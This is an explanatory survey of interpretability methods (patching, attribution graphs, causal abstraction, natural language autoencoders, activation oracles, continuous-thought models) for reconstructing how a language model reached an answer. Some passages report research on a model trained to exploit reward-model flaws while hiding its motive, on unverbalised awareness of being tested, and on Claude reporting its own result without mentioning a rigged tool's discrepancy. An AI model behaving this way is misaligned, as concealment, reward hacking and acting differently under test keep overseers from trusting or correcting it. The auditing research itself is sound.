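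*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar contrast in two Qwen models acting as agents, which issue commands and receive observations. Patching the directions that reveal the state of the environment had little effect on the next command, but patching activations across the earlier history had a large effect, especially in the middle layers.

The object experiment covers only one model and histories with two swaps, and its result depends on the model answering immediately. Dai and Fan repeated the patch on 40 histories where it had changed the answer, but let the model reason in writing first. In 38 of the 39 complete responses, the model restated the starting positions, applied both swaps and gave the correct location. If a model reasoned in writing before it answered, an auditor who replays the case with reasoning switched off could therefore identify a dependence that had no effect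 on the original answer.

### Attribution graphs

Patching tests a few activations at a time, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. An attribution graph is meant to show the whole route from a prompt to its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's feedforward steps. It consists of features, units that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they kept the attention weights from the original run and added an error term wherever the substitute's output differed from the model's. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so they could calculate every connection, discard the weak ones and group similar features.

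Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use an association between the two cities as well as the two-step route.

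The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers had to check it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, but it doesn't measure how much the direct connection contributed.

Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs were incomplete, with error terms standing for computation that the features don't capture. The graphs also hold attention weights fixed, so they can show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to that position. In the bracket task that Sharma and colleagues studied, the main part of the work was finding the matching bracket, which a graph of this kind would not explain.

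### What the auditor has to be able to run

All of these methods require the model. An attribution graph needs the weights and the activations from a full run, and the interventions that test it need further runs. For patching, the auditor can replay the original run to get the clean activations, but the corrupted and patched runs are new. They show what the answer depends on when the model processes these alternatives. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the conclusions hold only for the kinds of prompts compared. If replacing tungsten with gold changes the answer to 85, the model may still add incorrectly for an element it has rarely seen.

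An auditor can still use a saved activation as a donor if they have the model that produced it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers save activations from each token of a written chain of thought. They insert these one at a time into a new run of the same model, which they have told to give only the answer, and check whether it answers correctly. A correct answer shows that the activation can lead to the right answer in the new run, but the original run may not have depended on it, because the rest of the chain of thought might have been enough.

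The activation after the last layer is a poor choice for this test. When Dai and Fan copied it from one counting run to another at the last position, the first token of the donor's answer appeared in all 20 trials for each of the six models, as expected, because the output layer reads only that activation. If the auditor copied the final activation that produced "80" into another run, the model would output "80" however the original run had reached it.

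An auditor who has only a single activation vector, without the model, can't even do that, because they can't see how a change would affect later layers or look for the 74 in earlier ones.

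## Could several different routes fit the same evidence?

An auditor may find the 74 in an activation, patch it, see the answer change as predicted, and still be wrong about how the model reached 80. Another explanation might pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation passes the same fixed set of tests.

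### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose a model must add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74), carbon (6) and oxygen (8). One procedure adds 74 and 6 to get 80, then adds 8. Another adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then adds that to 74. Both give 88, and they agree for every other choice of elements, so auditors can't tell which one the model used from its answers alone, however many questions they ask.

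Patching can. The auditor picks an activation that might contain a partial sum and replaces it with the one from a question about gold (79), nitrogen (7) and neon (10). Each account of what the activation contains now predicts a different answer:

| What the activation contains | Value from the other run | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 86 | 86 + 8 = 94 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 17 | 74 + 17 = 91 |
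| Only the first number | 79 | 79 + 6 + 8 = 93 |
| The final total | 96 | 96 |

The choice of elements matters because, if the auditor had changed only tungsten to gold, the prediction would have been 93 whether it was based on the sum of the first two numbers or on the first number alone.

Even if the model answers 94, the activation might contain 79 and 7 rather than their sum, 86, and a later layer might add them. Both explanations predict the same answer for every donor question, so the auditor would have to patch a narrower part of the activation and see whether the two numbers can change separately.

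### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could test huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1.

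The researchers first deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 reduced networks that still computed XOR perfectly. For each network, they counted the ways to assign every neuron a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found 536 on average and 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each formula predicts. They found matches for both formulas, with a combined total of 159 different placements in the network.

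Some of these competing explanations are nearly equivalent, so counting them separately overstates how much they differ. In a second XOR network, four formulas passed the intervention tests. Two of them describe the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped, so one has "A or B" where the other has "neither A nor B". Each also fitted in two places, because two neurons tracked the same thing. An auditor could reasonably treat these two formulas, in either place, as one explanation. The other two formulas contain extra intermediate steps, so they describe different computations.

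Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four tasks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the deletion method, and from 8 to 3,700 with the formula method. Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one.

### Different circuits in language models

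These are toy networks, but researchers have since found different circuits for the same task in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a standard test in which GPT-2 completes a sentence about two people. If Mary and John go to a store and the text continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The researchers searched for a circuit that could do this alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Twenty circuits found this way had 11 connections in common.

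Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single privileged mechanism. Their result shows that each circuit can do the task alone, but not that the intact model relies on each one. The 11 connections the circuits share also reached over 90% accuracy on their own, which looks like a common core. But when the researchers searched for circuits separately for each order of names in the sentences, they found working circuits without the three most important connections.

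Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. A core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers that used two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

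*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that for other tasks, by contrast, a circuit found on one variant of a task can work poorly on another. To tell whether the model uses one mechanism or two, the auditor therefore has to run each circuit on the other's inputs, not just compare the circuit diagrams.

Two circuits that fit the same evidence may compute the same intermediate values. Not knowing which one the model uses is therefore a bigger problem for an engineer who wants to repair a component than for an auditor who wants those values.

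### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction is a formal framework for matching a model to an algorithm. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, researchers write down the algorithm's variables, propose where the model represents each one, and check whether changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. In the example with three elements, they would swap the 80 for an 86 and check whether the model answers 94. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

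A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train a map that rotates the activation until the variable lies in a few chosen entries. A rotation is linear, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

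- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The algorithm's steps can be lined up with the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation that identifies the question contains enough information to run any algorithm on that question. Suppose a model computes 74 + 6 + 8 by adding 74 and 6 first. A complex enough map can still calculate from the activation the 14 that the other procedure would have reached by adding 6 and 8. When the auditor replaces the 14 with 17, the map converts this back into some activation that makes the model output 91. The model therefore passes the test even though the map added 6 and 8.

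Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, which reached perfect accuracy on a two-name version of the task with Pythia models whose weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but their most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

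### When removing a component misleads

An auditor can also reject the right explanation, because removing a component that has a backup can make it look unused. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how other components compensate for a removed one when models recall facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports imperfect, noisy compensation in several models and across ordinary training text.

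*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for compensation than backup components that switch on when another is removed. Some later components counteract a signal whenever it is present, so they stop when it disappears. Suppose an attention head adds 10 to the score of "80" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3. Removing the head lowers the score by only 7, because the neuron no longer subtracts anything. The neuron seems to have compensated for the missing head, and the head's own contribution looks smaller than it was.

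To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal's strength instead of just removing it. They propose that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. In the example, own is 0 and γ is −3. An emergency part's contribution would stay constant until the signal became weak enough, then rise.

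The researchers studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Lines fitted to the components' contributions at three signal strengths predicted their contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. But the researchers had selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common among other components.

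An auditor who removes one part at a time will miss other backups. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three most important connections from an otherwise intact GPT-2, accuracy stayed above 99%. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

Removal can also make a component look more relevant than it is. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had a small Qwen model choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needs these neurons, but they provide no evidence about why it chose one city over the other.

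### When a patch opens a new route

A patch along one direction can change the answer through a route that was inactive in the original run, as in the earlier example with a diagonal direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe what they consider a real case in GPT-2, on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction in the hidden values of one feedforward step to represent the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%. Patching all 3,072 hidden values, which includes that direction, slightly increased the lead.

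The step compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on later steps. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in such dimensions, the patch reduced the lead by only 13.5%. They inferred that the original patch had activated a dormant route by using differences that don't affect later steps. The same removal made little difference for a direction in the residual stream.

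Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject a sound explanation. They use a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input to its first and third hidden units and keeps the second at 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit alone carries the input to the output. If the input is 1 and the auditor replaces the third unit's value with its value from a run with input 5, the output becomes 5. After the auditor removes the part of the third unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gives only 1.8, so the test would count even the third unit as an illusion.

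Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. The right name's lead over the other name can halve when its probability falls only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so three effects of this size would together change the answer.

The deeper disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues don't regard such routes as illusions, because they are facts about how the network responds. Those facts may be enough for an engineer who wants to control the model, but an auditor reconstructing a past run needs to know which route was active then. The auditor should be suspicious when a narrow patch works but patching the whole step does not.

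### Ruling out rivals

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the model represents the variable linearly, but they have no general way to decide how complex a map should be. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also mislead, for example by making a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends using separate parts of the model for each variable, penalising maps that ignore real influences, and changing several variables at once. These measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

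Auditors can also test an explanation on interventions that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complex maps on names the maps hadn't been trained on, accuracy was low. But the maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models. The new cases therefore have to differ in ways that rule out success by memorisation.

Yavuz measured how far such tests narrow the choice in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question had a hidden step, such as Simba in a question that leads from *The Lion King* to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a run that asked only for the first step made the model prefer that step's answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases. The same neurons had a similar effect when Yavuz rephrased the question but a much weaker effect on other questions, which rules out a purely general disturbance. Yet in 17 of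 the 28 cases, either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to change the preference. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer.

The auditor can also use a less detailed description. To establish that the model identified Simba as a step toward Scar, it doesn't matter which of two groups of neurons represented the name. But a coarser description isn't always more useful. In five models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task but much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

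All of these tests compare explanations that someone has already proposed, and Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic method for choosing which explanations to test. An auditor who tests only the two orders of addition could miss that the model adds the units and the tens separately.

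## Can another model describe the reasoning from a single activation?

An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words, could suggest explanations that an auditor hasn't thought to test. It can write a sentence about adding two atomic numbers, whereas a lens can rank "74" above other tokens. If such sentences were reliable, an auditor could take a single activation from just before the "80" and read how the model reached that number.

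### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training a verbalizer is difficult because nobody knows the right description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this with a second model, the reconstructor, which has to regenerate the activation from the description alone. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed. Training repeats four steps:

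1. The target processes a text. The researchers take its activation at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up, and rescale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction in which the activation replaces the embedding of one token. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, without seeing the text, the target's output or any question.
3. The reconstructor reads the description and produces a vector.
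4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its vector closer to the original activation, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error.

The error is the squared distance between the two vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

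If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list its guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both parts of the NLA on these lists, which taught the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses and gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

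The training doesn't require descriptions to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. In the extreme case, a description that quoted the whole prompt would allow a perfect reconstruction but contain nothing about the reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some quoting, although the descriptions are too short to repeat a long text. They found little sign of a private code between the two models, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

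### Asking an oracle instead

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about an activation. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained one on cases where they knew the answer. For example, they told a model to act like a pirate and saved its activations as it read a question about the colour of the sky. They then gave those activations to a copy of the model and trained it to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added more varied training tasks, and their oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks.

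An auditor can ask an oracle directly which numbers the model added. But the oracle can also use the question to invent a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the released oracles for Qwen3 often give answers too vague to check and invent details when pressed to be specific. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from better training data.

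### Finding a hidden belief

NLAs have been most useful to auditors for finding beliefs that a model doesn't voice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by generating descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as aware if any description clearly referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed awareness in 16% of tests for destructive behaviour while coding, although Claude never mentioned it in those tests, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in ordinary use.

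Nobody can observe directly whether the model held this belief, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic did not raise it in any of eleven evaluations. This is good evidence that the measure tracks the belief, but the percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. In one blackmail scenario, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than Claude's own written reasoning did.

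The researchers also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. It had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed the motive behind them. AI agents had to find that motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, and agents with other tools in less than 3%. Success depended on which layer the NLA read. This NLA read activations from just below the middle of the model, while NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way up revealed individual habits but not the motive.

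One case came closer to reconstructing how a model reached its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions at several tokens suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account with causal evidence. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

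### Reading a calculation just before the answer

*Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the most direct test with a single activation. It used about 900 competition problems, roughly two-thirds from US middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. Hu and Greenblatt tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have publicly available trained NLAs. Each model saw ten example problems, read the new problem five times and had to answer immediately. The verbalizer then described one activation from the last position before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every description.

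Gemma answered 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 18%, and many of their answers may have been guesses, so Hu and Greenblatt focused on the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of these. Qwen's descriptions were not very useful.

| What the description contained | Gemma, correct answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, correct answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
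| The model's answer, singled out from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something resembling a chain of thought | 16% | 1 of 78 | 16% | 0 of 78 |

So even when Gemma was right, only about seven of the 45 descriptions resembled a chain of thought. An auditor is more likely to investigate a wrong answer, but only 6% of Gemma's descriptions before wrong answers even hinted at a mistake that might explain the answer.

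One of the best descriptions came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant numbers. Only one description of a wrong answer resembled a chain of thought. The problem asked how many three-digit numbers have different prime digits in increasing order. There are four prime digits, so the correct answer is the number of ways to choose three from four, which is 4. Gemma answered 10, and the description mentioned choosing three from five, which gives 10.

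Even a good description can leave it unclear how the model reached its answer. When Gemma correctly said that an octagon has 20 diagonals, the description contained the right formula, n(n − 3)/2. But Gemma might have memorised the answer and recalled the formula without using it.

### Could the verbalizer have made it up?

A confabulation is a plausible account of reasoning that isn't based on the reasoning that took place. Hu and Greenblatt tested for this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions of what the model was thinking from each problem statement and ten examples of the verbalizer's style, without the activation. A single invented description usually led to a worse reconstruction than the verbalizer's description did, but the best of ten invented ones led to an equally good reconstruction.

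This result means that a good reconstruction is no evidence that a description contains anything about the reasoning beyond what someone could guess from the problem. That is a serious weakness, since *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that reconstruction is the main way users judge these descriptions. The result doesn't prove that the real descriptions are invented, because picking the best of ten also uses the activation when the researchers compare each reconstruction with it.

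Changing one number in a problem is a more demanding check. Hu and Greenblatt took a question about how many cans of soup someone can buy for a dollar at 24 cents each, and varied the price so that the answer changed. Nothing else in the wording changed, so the activations before the answer differ only because of the price and what the model computed from it. A description that conveys only "a division problem about money" gives the same reconstruction for every price, so a useful description here must also convey what varies.

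The researchers compared each reconstruction with a fixed guess, the average activation across all the prices. The fixed guess was closer to the actual activation for all three NLAs. An NLA can score an FVE of 0.7 on ordinary text and fail this way, because FVE measures error against the much larger differences between unrelated texts. An NLA can still detect a difference smaller than its own error if its reconstructions move in the right direction when the price changes. Gemma's clearly did, Llama's did weakly, and Qwen's seemed not to respond to the price at all.

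Hu and Greenblatt also tried to confirm descriptions by intervening in the model. One problem asks for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest Carmichael number is 561. The researchers replaced this mistake in the description with the correct task, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to Gemma's activation. Gemma then answered 6.

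The controls suggest that this correction was weak evidence that the description had identified the cause of the mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake without the description. Across 65 problems, edits of this kind corrected 11 answers, while the vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10, so almost any disturbance seems to have been enough to correct Gemma's answer on some problems.

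An oracle for Qwen3 8B confabulated more obviously. When Hu and Greenblatt gave it activations from the problem text, it wrote fluent solutions that reached the right answer about as often even when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle had apparently recovered the problem and solved it itself. In another case, Qwen had to divide 128 students into teams of at most eight and correctly answered 16. The oracle, given other activations, described dividing 32 people into groups of eight to get 4. The graders still gave this explanation top marks for coherence.

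A verbalizer can also fill gaps from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method got 64% right on average, and so did the same model when given only the text. In further tests, verbalizers that had knowledge the target model lacked often used it to answer. A verbalizer could therefore supply the 74 itself, as the judge could in the experiments with filler dots.

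### Would better verbalizers help?

Hu and Greenblatt give several reasons not to generalise too far from their results. The models are small by current standards and may do little hidden reasoning for a verbalizer to find. Gemma also may not have settled on its answer by the layer the verbalizer read. A probe predicted the first token of the answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the verbalizer's layer it did no better than always guessing "1". That could explain why a description omits the answer, but not why it omits steps the model had already completed.

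They also suggest that further training might help, because the NLAs reconstruct activations so imperfectly. Later evidence is mixed. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and ran a similar test on 4,913 maths problems. The share of problems for which a description named a plausible technique rose during the first 100 rounds of training, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that naming the technique may contribute little to reconstruction, so information that contributes more displaces it. Their test is lenient, because only one of five descriptions has to name a plausible technique, and it wouldn't detect whether the verbalizer had guessed the technique from the problem.

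Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, and briefly rewarded true statements at the end of training. Together, these changes improved most of their scores. But an auditor using such a verbalizer needs either a fuller set of saved activations or a replay.

False details may increase with training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in Claude. In four NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the target had read. Yet a judge shown only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten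 candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about a real name, but gave three wrong names.

### A theme is easier to recover than a sequence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable. They recommend reading descriptions for themes and checking them by other means.

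This helps an auditor who wants to know whether the model believed it was being tested. That belief is a theme that may persist through a long response, giving the verbalizer many chances to detect it. The 74, however, is a specific detail that may be present at only a few layers and positions, and a description that changes it to 79 gets the only important part wrong.

The order of the steps is even harder to recover. A single activation comes from one layer, so it can reveal the order only if that layer contains a record of it. In the octagon problem, Hu and Greenblatt ran the verbalizer on neighbouring layers and found that the formula first appeared at layer 38 and the answer at layer 39. This suggests that the formula came before the answer, but finding that order took several activations.

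Descriptions also rarely include causal relationships. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers asked an AI agent to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, and it did no better with access to an NLA or an activation oracle than with the transcript alone. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

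An auditor can still use a description to decide what to test, and then edit it as Hu and Greenblatt edited the description of Carmichael numbers. If the description mentions 74, the auditor can change the number to 79 and check whether the answer changes from 80 to 85. Edits taken from unrelated questions should not have the same effect.

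## What if the model reasons in vectors or loops instead of words?

An ordinary transformer can pass a late layer's result back to an early layer only as a token. Two newer designs remove this limit. A continuous-thought model feeds the final layer's vector at one position into the first layer at the next position, without choosing a token. A looped model runs each token through the same layers several times before it produces an output. Biran and colleagues created this kind of route by hand when they copied late activations into earlier layers. Both designs also let a model do more of its work without expressing it in text, so an auditor has to rely more on activations.

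### Feeding a vector back

Much of the research on continuous thoughts uses two designs, Coconut and CODI. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) explains both. After the question, a special marker switches the model from text to continuous thoughts. The model then uses its final-layer activation at each position as the input to the next position, in place of a token embedding. CODI first transforms the activation with a small trained network. After a fixed number of these steps, six in the experiments below, a second marker switches the model back to text and it writes the answer.

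Both designs learn from written solutions. Coconut's training starts with solutions in words and replaces one written step at a time with a vector until no words are left. CODI learns to solve problems both in words and in vectors, and its training makes the activations at a key token more similar between the two.

The vector from one step becomes the start of the residual stream at the next position, where later layers can overwrite it as they can any embedding. The keys and values from the earlier position stay in the KV cache, so the model can still attend to them. But the auditor loses the token, which in a normal replay keeps the run close to the original despite rounding differences. Without it, a small error in the first vector passes into the second and then the third. The error is probably harmless over six steps but might not be over thousands. A developer can prevent this by saving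 the vectors. In Llama 3.2 1B, each vector has 2,048 entries and takes about four kilobytes at 16 bits per entry, roughly a thousand times the size of a saved token.

### Two numbers in six vectors

The vectors can be quite readable. Researchers tested a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B with three-step math problems. In one example, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each current member recruits 2 people. The expected working is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. Across 1,000 problems of this kind, the researchers used the logit lens to find the first intermediate value (here 8) at the third vector and the second (16) at the fifth. The final answer did not appear in the vectors, because the training solutions left out the last step.

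The researchers then used patching to test whether the model relied on these values. They replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate value and fell markedly if they had a different one. Replacing the other vectors had no effect in either case. Replacing the fifth vector with the average for a different number also made the model give the answer that followed from that number far more often than replacing it with a random vector did. This still happened in only a minority of cases, probably because the question still pointed to the original answer.

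In a further test, they obscured the numbers in the question by averaging its activations over 50 versions with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal runs. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, so the vectors seem to contribute mostly those values. The rest of the normal accuracy must depend on the question, since the model can work out part of the answer directly from it.

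This is stronger evidence than a readout alone, but the conditions were favourable. Every problem had exactly two intermediate values, and the model had learned to solve similar problems in words. A model that learned to reason in vectors through trial and error, without written examples, might represent its steps in ways that the logit lens can't detect.

### When the vectors are unnecessary

Before reading the vectors, an auditor should check whether the answer depends on them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by inserting the closing marker after zero to five vectors to cut the reasoning off. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles. The puzzles give a series of "is-a" statements and ask whether something belongs to a category. On the puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors.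 Comparable models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their written reasoning to reach a stable answer.

This undermines the suggestion by Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut, that the model was exploring several paths at once. They based it on the probabilities that Coconut's vectors assigned to different branches of a puzzle. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the model may do some search, either in the vectors or while reading the question. But if the answer is the same without the vectors, a pattern in them can't explain how the model reached it.

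Coconut and CODI had still beaten models that answered immediately, at least on the harder puzzles. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, reason in words first, or reason in vectors first, so that all three modes benefited from the same training. Coconut then did equally well on the puzzles without the vectors, and CODI's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The earlier gains therefore probably came from training on worked solutions rather than from the vectors.

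Solving the arithmetic problems did require some of the vectors, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the reasoning path in those problems. One problem says that Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and asks how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. In Coconut, the top-ranked tokens of successive vectors included 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70, which matches the order of the textbook solution.

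To look for such sequences automatically, they took the top ten tokens for each vector and searched backwards from the answer for every step of a known correct solution. At best, the search found the complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly. It did so less often when the models answered incorrectly.

The search works only if someone already has the solution, and they may see what they expect among the ten candidates per vector. A second method, which doesn't need the solution, is to propose steps that a vector might encode, change the question and check whether the vector's top tokens change as predicted. For example, if Carmen solves six crosswords instead of three, the 30 should become 60. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a path this way for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

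A verified path shows that the vectors respond to the question as the proposed steps predict, but patching is needed to show that the answer depends on those vectors. The method's low success rate for wrong answers limits its use in investigations, though failure to find a path could be a warning that the answer is wrong.

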